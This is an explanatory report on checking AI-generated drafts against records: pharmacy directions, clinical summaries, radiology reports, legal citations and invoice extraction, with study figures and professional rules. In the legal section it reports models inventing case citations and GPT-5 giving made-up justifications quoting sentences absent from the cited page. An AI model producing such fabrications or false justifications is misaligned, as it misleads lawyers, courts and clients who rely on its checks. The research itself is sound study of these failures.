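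MEDIC suggests wording to the technician without letting a model write it freely. Rules first expand abbreviations and clean up the text. A small language model then extracts the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra information, such as "for pain", from the direction. Software assembles these parts into a standard sentence, using a catalogue that combines RxNorm, the US Food and Drug Administration's drug directory and Amazon's own data.

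The system halts and makes no suggestion if

- an extracted part conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet that the patient should take;
- the model extracts two values for the same part;
- there is a dose but no verb, for drugs that need one;
- there is no frequency; or
- the drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

These rules stopped about 20% of suggestions, a figure that Amazon rounded to the nearest multiple of 20% for confidentiality.

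MEDIC's main advantage was that it withheld suggestions on difficult prescriptions. The researchers compared it with a general text model they had trained on 1.5 million past directions. They counted near-misses, meaning errors that a pharmacist would have to catch and send back before the drug reached the patient. On 1,200 past prescriptions, the general model produced 1.51 times as many near-misses as MEDIC. On the prescriptions where MEDIC made a suggestion, however, the general model produced only 0.58 times as many. It did better on these ordinary cases, but its errors on the difficult ones, where its confidence scores were misleadingly high, made it worse overall. An early version of Claude, with ten worked examples in its prompt, produced 4.38 times as many near-misses as MEDIC overall.

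When Amazon put MEDIC into live use, near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the pharmacy's previous software, which combined rules and machine learning. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. Near-misses are errors that somebody caught, so the count would also have fallen if good suggestions had made pharmacists less watchful. The study didn't collect feedback from patients, which might have helped to distinguish these explanations.

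MEDIC's second function compares the doctor's direction with what the technician typed, part by part. It flagged 95.1% of past near-misses. Pharmacists had already caught all of these errors, so the test doesn't measure how well MEDIC finds errors that pharmacists overlook. Pais and colleagues note that performance in live use differed from this figure, partly because of unpredictable human behaviour and poor data. The function was weaker on verbs and dose forms, mainly because the catalogue was incomplete.

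Neither function can reliably detect a doctor's prescribing error. The extraction model is meant to reproduce what the doctor wrote, errors included, and the catalogue covers only some parts of the direction for each drug. If the doctor writes "daily" for a weekly drug, the technician's copy will match the prescription. The study also covered only directions with a single dose and frequency. These made up over 98% of the total, but more complicated ones carry more risk.

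### Checking free text against the record

A sentence such as "the patient improved after surgery" has no catalogue entry. To check it, software has to find the relevant parts of the patient's record and interpret them. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system that does this in three steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into separate statements and splits the patient's notes into facts.
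2. For each statement, software searches the record for the most relevant facts, up to 50 of them.
3. The model compares the statement with those facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed, with a reason.

"Not supported" means the record contradicts the statement or only partly backs it. In one example, a summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. Nursing notes showed that the intubation was for a procedure, and VeriFact labelled the statement not supported. A search for matching words could easily have missed the error, since the record mentions both the shock and the intubation.

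The researchers tested the system on summaries for 100 intensive-care patients, some written by doctors and some by a model. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements. Three of them judged each statement, and the majority verdict became the reference. Other researchers can test their own checkers against these labels, which are available in PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026).

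On the model-written summaries, VeriFact matched the reference on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single-fact claims. The clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% and 88.5%, respectively. Chung and colleagues take this to suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But the comparison favours VeriFact because the reference was the clinicians' majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes. A single clinician would also match that vote more often than they would match another clinician.

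High agreement is also easier to reach when most statements are true, as they were in the model-written summaries. A checker that labelled everything "supported" would score well without catching any errors. When at least one of the three clinicians labelled a statement "not supported", their average agreement was only 31% to 34%. That is about what would result if two clinicians agreed and the third dissented every time, so the three probably seldom agreed that a statement lacked support.

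The results depended on how much of the record the model was given. With the best search method, agreement on single-fact claims rose from 70.9% with five retrieved facts to 88.8% with 50. A "not addressed" label can therefore mean that the search failed to find the right note.

VeriFact did worse on the summaries doctors had written, with agreement of about 79% even when the researchers merged the two negative labels. The doctors had drawn on conversations and notes from other wards that the test records didn't include. If a clinician adds a true fact from the bedside to a draft, the software will tend to flag it.

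It also treats everything in the record as true, including old errors that later notes corrected. Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the summaries and checked them, so a consistent misreading could pass unnoticed. Like any check that starts from the summary, this one can't find omissions.

### Omissions and hallucinations in 450 notes

That last limitation matters because omissions are common. Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes on 25 primary care consultations using 18 setups, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The notes left out relevant information from 1,712 (3.45%) of the 49,590 sentences in the consultation transcripts. Hallucinations appeared in 191 (1.47%) of the 12,999 sentences in the notes.

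The notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, or about 0.64 and 0.19 per note. A larger share of the hallucinations were major (44%, compared with 16.7% of the omissions), but there were far more omissions overall. A checker like VeriFact addresses only the hallucinations.

These rates are averages over good and bad setups. Across 25 notes, one revision of the prompt cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Another setup, in which the model listed the facts before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. A hospital that changes its prompt should therefore measure its error rates again, even if the model stays the same.

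### Why most alarms are false

At a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence, a filter with the 80% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate from the first example would flag mostly accurate sentences. Only about 11% of flagged sentences would contain a hallucination, and about 5% would contain a major one.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tried to reduce false alarms in proofreading radiology reports. People had written these reports, but checking AI drafts raises the same problem of false alarms. The researchers used 1,000 real reports, split equally among X-rays, ultrasounds, CT scans and MRI scans, and added no artificial errors.

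They compared three versions of the checker. The first gave the whole report to OpenAI's o3 in a single prompt. The second added an earlier step in which a small, cheap model cut the report down to its findings and conclusions. The third also cut the report down, but then had o3 list possible errors in one prompt and re-examine them in another. Precision in the table is the share of flagged reports that contained an error.

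| | Single prompt | Strip, then check | Strip, check, re-examine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports with a real error | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| False alarms | 179 | 151 | 74 |
| Precision | 6.3% | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Model cost per 1,000 reports | $9.72 | $6.85 | $5.57 |

The extra steps more than halved the number of flagged reports and caught every error that the single prompt had found, but five out of six flags were still wrong. If nearly all the unflagged reports were correct, the share of correct reports flagged by mistake fell from about 18% to 7.5%. That share would have to fall to about 1.4% for half the flags to be right.

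Doctors reviewed only the flagged reports, so the study can't show how many errors all three versions missed. The researchers also tested the checkers on two collections of 300 chest X-ray reports. The final version had a precision of 13.3% on one and 10.5% on the other, but these figures are very uncertain because each collection had only two known errors.

Some early false alarms were simple misreadings. For example, the checker treated "no masses" in the soft tissue of the pelvis as contradicting tumours in the pelvic bones. Re-examination removed many of these errors. In a sample of 30 false alarms from the final version, the checker flagged clinically equivalent wording in 16 cases and reported a contradiction without enough support in 13.

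These subtler alarms may take longer to judge, which would reduce the savings. At one minute per flagged report, the final version would save about $497 per 1,000 reports compared with the single prompt, nearly all of it from radiologists' time. The result also depended on the model, as precision fell to 8.1% when the researchers replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so a current model might do better.

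Tests with artificial errors can hide this problem. If half the reports in a test contained an error, a checker with an 80% catch rate and the same 7.5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 91%. A hospital that bought the checker because of that figure would soon find its precision lower in practice.

### What no database can settle

A proofreading system can find a contradiction in a radiology report. A tumour that the radiologist overlooked doesn't create a contradiction, so someone has to look at the images to find it.

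Other questions have no reference answer to look up. A database can show that two drugs interact, but whether a patient should take both anyway depends on how ill the patient is and what the alternatives are. A medical record may show that a rash followed a new drug without showing that the drug caused it. Kim, Oh and Jeong found that models were consistently better at finding drugs and reactions in clinical notes than at judging whether one had caused the other. Choosing between two plausible diagnoses and deciding which details a summary can safely leave out also take clinical judgement.

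Clinicians still make these decisions and must verify the draft. The Joint Commission's signature requirement applies even when a model writes the draft and a checker labels every sentence "supported". At Amazon Pharmacy, pharmacists verify the typed directions whether or not MEDIC suggested them. Kim, Oh and Jeong conclude from their 83 studies that the evidence supports supervised use for tasks such as extraction and triage, but not autonomous decisions about drug safety. They call for accountable human oversight before any high-stakes use.

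Kim, Lee and colleagues list legal liability for missed errors among the issues that hospitals would face in using their system. In practice, a clinician's signature covers the whole document, including the sentences that no software flagged and the facts that the model left out.

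## Checks of legal citations and the propositions they support

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for all of it, including the citations to earlier cases on which most legal arguments rest. A language model can get these citations wrong in several ways. Software can catch an invented case almost as easily as an invented drug name, but finding out whether a real case supports the argument usually means reading it.

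### Six checks on one citation

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) as an example of a US case citation. The case starts on page 762 of volume 997 of a series of law reports, the relevant passage is on page 767, and a federal appeals court decided the case in 1993. Checking the citation takes up to six steps.

| Check | What settles it |
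|---|---|
| The case exists | Database lookup |
| The name matches the reference | Database lookup |
| The quotation is exact | Text comparison with the opinion |
| The cited page is right | Text search if there is a quotation, otherwise reading |
| The case supports the proposition | Reading |
| The case is still good law | Lookup of later decisions, then reading |

The lookup has to compare the name as well as the reference. One model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". That reference exists, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

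A case can be real and correctly referenced but not support the proposition it is cited for. In one filing that Liu and colleagues describe, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise defamatory words and where they came from. The case exists, but the opinion doesn't discuss that question.

The last check matters because courts overrule decisions and legislatures change statutes. A citator, a database of later decisions that mention a case, can find possible problems, but someone has to read those decisions. For example, one brief cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia* and notes that the court later vacated the judgment "on other grounds", so a lawyer might still be able to use the reasoning.

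A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its statements of law are correct. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that models did well on established Indian contract law but were often confidently wrong about recent changes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. The rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7%. An uncertainty filter tends to pass such errors, as it does with the superseded clinical rules described earlier.

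### Fabricated cases in court

The best-known errors fail the first check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief with citations ChatGPT had invented. The court called such conduct "an abuse of the adversary system", and later courts have quoted the phrase. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early cases often said they hadn't known AI could make things up, or had thought of it as a legal database like Westlaw.

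Sanctions haven't stopped fabricated citations from appearing in court filings. Liu and colleagues found over 1,000 filings that contain them, and the number is growing every year. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports over 2,293 incidents from a public database.

Newer models still fabricate citations. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models, each of which had once been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They modelled the prompts on real filings that contained fabricated citations. The models produced more than 8,000 citations. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases.

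The rate of hallucinated citations fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. It then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025, an increase too large to attribute to chance. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the 1.23% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.57% rate.

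Newer models also put more citations in each document and use less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited over 500 times in other decisions, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. Less famous cases may fit the argument better, but they take longer to check. The experiment ended with GPT-5.1, so current models may do better or worse.

### Agents that check citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements that older models had written about what a case decided, of which 258 were wrong. They kept 390 of the 1,300 items for the final test.

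The checker was an agent, a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions. It could search the web, search inside an opinion, and look up citations in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. It kept a running list of what it had verified and could take up to 30 steps for each excerpt.

GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors as an agent, compared with 58.2% without tools. But only 40.8% of the agent's flags were correct. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of 84.4% and 40.8%, was 55.0%.

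Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, did better on F1 with the newer Opus 4.8 model. It scored 68.8%, with 76.1% of its flags correct and 62.8% of the errors caught. These rates imply about one false alarm per excerpt for GPT-5 and one per six excerpts for Claude Code. F1 weights the catch rate and the share of correct flags equally, but a lawyer who faces sanctions for a missed error might reasonably prefer GPT-5.

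| Share of errors caught | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference don't match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Quotation is inexact | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Page is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Content of the case is misstated | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The published rates imply that GPT-5 missed 49 of 314 errors: 25 wrong pages, 22 misstatements of content and 2 misquotations. Wrong pages were hard to catch partly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

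The 83.2% for misstated content is probably too favourable. Most of the 300 added statements were wrong, so a checker that flagged almost everything would have done well on them. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error, and a carefully written brief should contain far fewer, so false alarms would also make up a larger share of flags in practice.

The agent also often wasted steps by repeating a failed search when it should have concluded that the case didn't exist, and it ran out of steps in 18 of the 49 misses. GPT-5 needed 15 steps on average for an excerpt that typically had two citations. At that rate, the longest brief the researchers collected, which had over 1,000 citations, would take several thousand steps. But the agents found more than ten mistakes made by the people who wrote the old briefs, such as "216 F.3d" for "276 F.3d".

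### The right case and the wrong page

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether giving a model the cited text is enough for it to check a legal citation. Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the full document if the citation gave no page. It then had to answer whether the source supported the statement. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs.

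Verma altered the citations in three ways. When the case was replaced with one from an unrelated document, 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the changes. When the replacement came from the same document, and so usually dealt with related law, they caught 74% to 93%. Changes to the page alone were the hardest to spot, and the models caught 37% to 61% of these in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

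When given the text of the cited page, GPT-5 caught 77.0% of the wrong page citations in briefs. In the study by Liu and colleagues, where it had to find the text itself, it caught 52.8%. The datasets differ, but this suggests that better access to page-numbered opinions would help. It wouldn't be enough, since GPT-5 still missed nearly a quarter of the errors when it had the page.

The models often accepted a page because it was about the right subject. In one example, a court had quoted a case on the principle that statements must be analysed in context. Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its justification cited an explicit sentence about context that does not appear on the page. GPT-5 gave invented justifications like this for about two thirds of the wrong pages it missed. A lawyer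 who reads only the justification may be more confident in the citation than before the check.

A plain text search could catch many of these mistakes, and unlike a language model, it can't invent a sentence. Most of the altered citations came with a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the page. The search would have to allow for scanning errors, page breaks and the square brackets that lawyers use to mark changed words.

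Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. The table shows the results for three of the newer models.

| | Opinions: wrong pages caught | Opinions: false alarms | Briefs: wrong pages caught | Briefs: false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
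| The same, stricter prompt | 73.2% | 19.5% | 89.0% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| The same, stricter prompt | 51.5% | 5.1% | 77.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| The same, stricter prompt | 67.7% | 13.7% | 89.2% | 19.0% |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt makes models more sceptical of everything without making them more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false-alarm rate on opinions rose from 11.9% to 36.4%. It fits Opus 4.6 less well, because on briefs the share of wrong pages that Opus caught rose by 23 percentage points while its false-alarm rate rose by less than two.

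Even these false-alarm rates produce a lot of work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations in a firm's briefs point to the wrong page. With the stricter prompt, Opus 4.6 would catch about 15 of them and raise about 70 false alarms. GPT-5.4 would catch about 18 and raise over 200.

The true catch rates may be a little higher than published. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels on 84% to 88% of a small sample, so some of the altered pages may have supported the statement. But a wrong page is only a stand-in for the more serious error of citing a case for something it doesn't establish. Verma's early tests with pairs of closely connected cases, such as one that criticizes the other, suggest that models may do even worse on those.

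### When the database lacks the case

A lookup can also fail on a correct citation. About 10% of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected weren't in CourtListener, mostly because they used reference numbers from the subscription services Westlaw and Lexis. The test included 132 such citations, all correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code flagged 10.9%.

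The stronger agents looked for other evidence. GPT-5 confirmed one unpublished decision, *Walters v. Benedict College*, by finding a court document that cited it. This approach is sensible, but a citation is weaker evidence than the decision itself, especially now that over a thousand filings cite cases that don't exist.

A checker should therefore report "not found" separately from "doesn't exist". *Falkor-IRAC* (2026), a research system for Indian law, blocks any answer whose chain of citations isn't in its database and reports that it can't verify the claim. This check depends on its reference list as heavily as the drug-name rule does. The test database held only 51 cases, and all four questions about bail timed out, partly because it contained so few bail decisions.

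Subscription databases cover more cases than free ones and include page numbers and later case history that free ones lack. But the AI research tools built on them also make mistakes. Williams cites research in which commercial tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 58% to 82% for general-purpose models. Those rates date from 2025 or earlier, so they describe older products. They also measure how well the tools answer legal questions, not how well they check a finished brief.

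People without lawyers are the least likely to have a subscription to a legal database. Canada has a free one, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of court decisions since 2001, and one tribunal there said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues point out that a US court can't assume the same.

### The duty to verify

Lawyers had to check their citations long before ChatGPT, and recent rules mostly extend this duty to AI output. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) tells lawyers to verify AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. It allows less checking if earlier testing gives the lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

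Part 161 of New York's court rules took effect on June 1, 2026, and includes a model rule that individual judges can adopt. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI for a filing must review the filing carefully and independently make sure that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. Signing the filing certifies this review, and the court can impose sanctions if the review was inadequate. The same applies to people who represent themselves.

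Lawyers may also need to check the other side's citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court sanctioned a lawyer for fabricated citations but refused to make the lawyer pay the opposing side. The opponents hadn't alerted the court to the fabrications and seem to have noticed them only after the court raised the matter. Verma suggests that courts may come to expect such checks, though the law is still developing.

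In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) updated its supervision guidance, *Effective supervision*, in June 2026. New Law Journal reports that the update added guidance on the use of AI. Firms must ensure that AI-assisted work receives "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement", and an authorised person must keep ultimate responsibility for it. The short section on AI doesn't specify which checks the reviewer should make. More generally, the guidance advises supervisors who check work to assess, among other things, whether it is accurate, meets the client's needs and follows the firm's policies.

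The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice that followed in August, is more specific about citations. It says solicitors should be assured that every case they cite to a court is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. This covers both whether the case exists and whether it supports the proposition, so a database lookup alone isn't enough. Supervisors can also be in breach if a junior colleague's false citations reach the court without adequate review.

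The notice relies heavily on *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), in which the court referred a solicitor and a barrister to their regulators over fabricated citations. The court said such a referral is likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court. The SRA adds that relying on AI would not be a defence. It received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026.

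Williams argues that these rules require care without providing the evidence lawyers need to exercise it. A lawyer who wants to check less because a tool has tested well needs error rates for that tool on that task, but the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks aren't available. Reviewing the output also can't reveal an important case that the model left out. A New York judge has described AI-drafted filings that omit binding appeal court decisions, and every citation in such a filing could still pass all six checks.

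### Does checking cancel the time saved?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Joshua Yuvaraj (2025), a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that the duty to verify removes most of the benefit of AI for lawyers. The paper measures the net value of AI as the time and money it saves minus the time and money spent checking its output. The argument is strong because models don't reliably distinguish true statements from false ones, and they are too opaque for a lawyer to tell which statements are safe to rely on. The duty not to mislead a court is personal and applies in full even if the tool is usually right. The lawyer therefore has to check everything, which takes longer the more work the model does.

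Newer models cite more cases, and more obscure ones. A model that reviews citations may give a false reason for approving a bad one. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports a view of Yuvaraj's that fits this: automated checking doesn't remove the work of verification, because the checker may have the same flaws. To find omissions, a lawyer has to repeat some of the research the model was supposed to replace.

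But Yuvaraj hasn't measured any of these costs. A shorter version of the argument, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), calls it a hypothesis. Slaw's reply, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), also criticizes the lack of evidence. It adds that lawyers use AI to save time on parts of a file, so its failure at legal research doesn't make it useless for other tasks. Verma didn't measure how long checking takes either.

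The result depends on how long the same work takes without AI. A lawyer who writes a brief unaided also has to read the cases, so using AI adds only the time spent looking up citations that may be false, reading cases the lawyer wouldn't have chosen and correcting the draft. The table gives hypothetical hours for one brief, assuming 12 minutes to read the relevant part of each case and 3 minutes to look up each citation and its quotations.

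| Hours | Unaided, 20 cases | AI draft, 20 cases | AI draft, 40 cases | AI draft, 40 cases, automatic lookups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding cases, or searching for missed ones | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reading cases | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Looking up citations and quotations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Writing, or prompting and revising | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **15** | **11** | **16** | **14** |

AI saves four hours with 20 cases, even though the lawyer reads every one. With 40 cases, using AI takes an hour longer than working without it, which is the full paradox. Automatic lookups turn that loss into a saving of one hour. The lawyer could save more time by deleting the 20 extra citations unread.

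The paradox is therefore most convincing for research and court documents, where the lawyer must read almost everything the model relies on. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes core legal work, which is hard to verify, from low-stakes tasks, which are easy to verify. For example, a lawyer who asks a model to shorten a letter they wrote can check the result in a minute or two.

Yuvaraj's objection to automated checking is also too broad. It applies to a language model that judges whether a case supports an argument, but not to a database lookup or a text search for a quotation, because neither predicts anything. The rules above require lawyers to make sure their citations are genuine, and a reliable lookup is a good way to do that. Software can therefore take over the first three checks for any case whose full text is in the database, as long as a person follows up on whatever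 it can't find.

Reading is much harder to hand over to software. A checker that misses 17% to 48% of wrong pages in briefs can help a lawyer decide what to read first, but the lawyer still needs to read the rest. Even a low average error rate wouldn't be enough. In litigation discovery, lawyers can use samples to estimate how many relevant documents a search has missed, but the SRA's notice applies to every authority in a filing, and a court that finds one false citation probably won't give weight to the firm's average error rate.

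## Checks against financial records and arithmetic

Many financial errors show up in arithmetic, whereas checking a legal argument eventually requires reading it. Accountants deliberately record the same facts in more than one way. A balance sheet lists what a company owns and how it financed those assets, and the two totals must match. The profit in the income statement must also appear in the cash flow statement. Banks put check digits in account numbers so that a computer can detect a typing mistake. Listed US companies also file their accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each figure for software, so a program can compare a quoted figure with the original.

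Finance therefore offers more hard checks than medicine or law, but figures can agree with each other and still be wrong.

### One invoice, three checks

Suppose a language model reads a builder's invoice and prepares the payment. It extracts a net price of £10,000, tax of £2,000, a gross price of £12,000 and the account number GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32.

Software first adds the net price and the tax and gets £12,000, the correct total. If the model had misread the £2,000 tax as £200, the sum would be £1,800 short and the software would hold the payment.

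The software next checks the account number, an IBAN (international bank account number), whose third and fourth characters are check digits. It moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from A = 10 to Z = 35, and divides the resulting number by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1. Here the converted number is 3214282912345698765432161182, which leaves 1. If the model had misread the final 2 of the account number as a 3, the remainder would be 28. The checksum catches any single wrong digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits. A random wrong number still passes about one time in 97.

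A fraudster's IBAN also has a valid checksum, so the software then looks up the builder in the company's list of approved suppliers and finds that the name and account number both match.

The payment is still wrong. The customer had already paid a £7,200 deposit, and the last line of the invoice gives the amount due as £4,800, but the model entered the gross price as the amount to pay. The sums are right, the account is valid and the builder is an approved supplier, but the builder will receive £7,200 too much. A duplicate invoice would also pass all three checks. Catching either mistake requires another record, such as the list of earlier payments.

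### What OCBC added to the rules

A bank can't write a rule for every pair of fields that a model might confuse. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, instead describes a scoring model trained to estimate whether each extracted value is right. The aim was straight-through processing, in which software approves a value without human review.

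Two models that read images, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, extracted values from 500 real invoices, 200 synthetic invoices and 200 advertising order forms. The scoring model then used 34 measurements, grouped into three channels.

The **perception** channel uses 11 measurements to assess whether the value was legible. These include image sharpness, the share of easily confused characters such as 0 and O, how closely the value matches the text that separate character-recognition software found at the same spot, and the extracting model's stated confidence.

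The **layout** channel checks whether the value comes from the usual place on the page. It finds the nearest label and measures the value's position relative to it. It then retrieves the 50 past documents with the most similar layout and calculates how likely that position is for that field. If the builder's earlier invoices always had the amount due at the bottom, a figure from the line above would get a lower score.

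The **validation** channel contains the rules for valid dates and currencies, plausible ranges, checksums, and sums such as net plus tax. It also records whether the second model extracted the same value.

A gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, uses all this to estimate the probability that the value is right. An acceptance gate approves the value if the probability is above a cut-off, which the researchers certified with the Learn-then-Test method described earlier. If the two extracting models disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher score.

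The scoring model separated right values from wrong ones much better than the extracting models' stated confidence or their agreement over five repeated readings (AUROC 0.90–0.99, compared with 0.54–0.74). Repetition helped little because the models often made the same mistake every time.

The table shows the share of fields the gate approved at each limit on the accepted-error rate. Ranges cover the two extracting models.

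| | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Real invoices** | | | |
| Stated confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–1.6% | 0.6–12.2% |
| Three channels | 20.7–21.4% | 39.3–42.6% | 58.0–61.1% |
| With the second model | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| **Synthetic invoices** | | | |
| Stated confidence | 0.1–1.4% | 0.1–7.0% | 0.4–18.1% |
| Three channels | 62.4–66.6% | 66.3–70.5% | 74.8–79.5% |
| With the second model | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
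| **Advertising forms** | | | |
| Stated confidence | 0.1–1.5% | 0.1–2.9% | 0.2–10.4% |
| Three channels | 25.7–35.9% | 60.5–66.9% | 78.7–79.7% |
| With the second model | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

At a 10% limit, the full system approved 49–72% of fields, compared with 0.1–7.0% for stated confidence. At 5%, it approved 68% of fields on the synthetic invoices but only 28% on the real ones. The real invoices vary more and are closer to what an accounts department receives.

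The extracting models' errors held these figures down. Gemini got only 63.9% of fields right on the synthetic invoices, so even a perfect filter could have approved only about 71% of fields at a 10% error rate (63.9 / 0.9). The three channels approved 70.5%, which left almost no room for improvement without a better extracting model, but such a model could have raised the figure a lot. On the real invoices, Gemini got 53.8% of fields right, which limited approval to about 60%, and the three channels approved 42.6%.

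### How much the rules contributed

Validation accounted for only about 12% of the scoring model's decisions, compared with 49% for layout and 39% for perception. Much of that 12% probably came from the second model's agreement, which was one of the strongest single signals. Jin and colleagues found that the rules added little because the documents contained no account numbers or other identifiers with a checksum, and the wrong values were usually well formed.

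One of their examples resembles the builder's invoice. Gemini gave a document's issue date as August 6, 2020, with 99.5% confidence. That date, in the footer, was when someone had printed the page, and the real issue date was July 21. The wrong date was legible and no date rule would reject it, but issue dates rarely appear in footers, so the scoring model gave it an 8.3% chance of being right. In another case, Gemini named the company that had sent a payment instead of the customer on the bill.

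The 12% measures how much the scoring model relied on validation when it also had the other channels, not how many errors the rules would catch by themselves. The researchers expect rules to matter more for documents such as trade orders, which contain account and security numbers. A bank should keep its checksum rule in any case, because it takes almost no effort to run and a wrong account number can send the whole payment to a stranger.

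The layout channel, by contrast, has little information to use when a supplier introduces a new template, so those documents tend to go to a person. Each one is then added to the index, and the channel can recognize the template after a few invoices.

### Is a 10% limit suitable for payments?

A 10% limit is far too loose for payments. On 1,000 fields from real invoices, the system would approve 494, of which up to 49 could be wrong. A payment also needs several fields to be right. If the supplier, account number, amount and due date each had an independent 10% chance of error, 34% of payments would contain at least one mistake. With a 5% chance of error per field, 19% would. Errors on the same invoice tend to occur together, which would lower these percentages, but not to a level that a finance director would accept.

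A 10% limit is also 16 times the 0.625% from the earlier cost example. Jin and colleagues call a single wrongly approved value a critical financial and compliance error, but the strictest limit they report is 5%.

A 10% limit could suit work in which errors are easy to correct, such as making old invoices searchable. For payments, the score is more useful for deciding which fields a clerk should check first. The published figures combine all types of field, so they don't show whether amounts and account numbers would meet separate, stricter limits. The researchers also don't describe any correction for errors that cluster within a document. Such clustering made certificates too optimistic in Gurram's test on receipts.

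### Reading the same invoice in two ways

The last gain in OCBC's system depends on a second model. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tried to get a similar benefit from GPT-4o alone by giving it two different tasks. In the first, GPT-4o extracted each field in turn, which tends to make a model invent values for missing fields. In the second, it scanned the whole document and listed what it found, which tends to miss inconspicuous fields. A value that appears only in the first output may be invented.

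Kumar's system, ExtractConf, combined the two readings with token probabilities, image quality and the position of the text. On invoices from the same collection as OCBC's real ones, it had an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.705 for average token probability and 0.744 for agreement over five repeated readings. Most of this gain came from character-recognition measurements, which reached 0.896 on their own. Blur in a digit can be measured even when the model's confidence in its transcription is very high. Adding the second reading to everything else raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928.

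In ExtractConf's top confidence band, 99.1% of values were right, which seems close to what payments need, but the test was too small to confirm that rate. It had only 267 fields, of which about 196 were right. The 99.1% therefore implies one error in roughly 110 fields, and the true error rate in that band could be above 4% at 95% confidence. The system transferred fairly well to shop receipts without retraining, with an AUROC of 0.858.

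### Recomputing figures from company filings

Analysts who ask a model about a company's annual report often want a figure that must be calculated, such as a profit margin or a growth rate. Text comparison can't verify a figure the report doesn't state. Wang's study of confident errors about filings, described earlier, also found many answers that used the right numbers in the wrong calculation.

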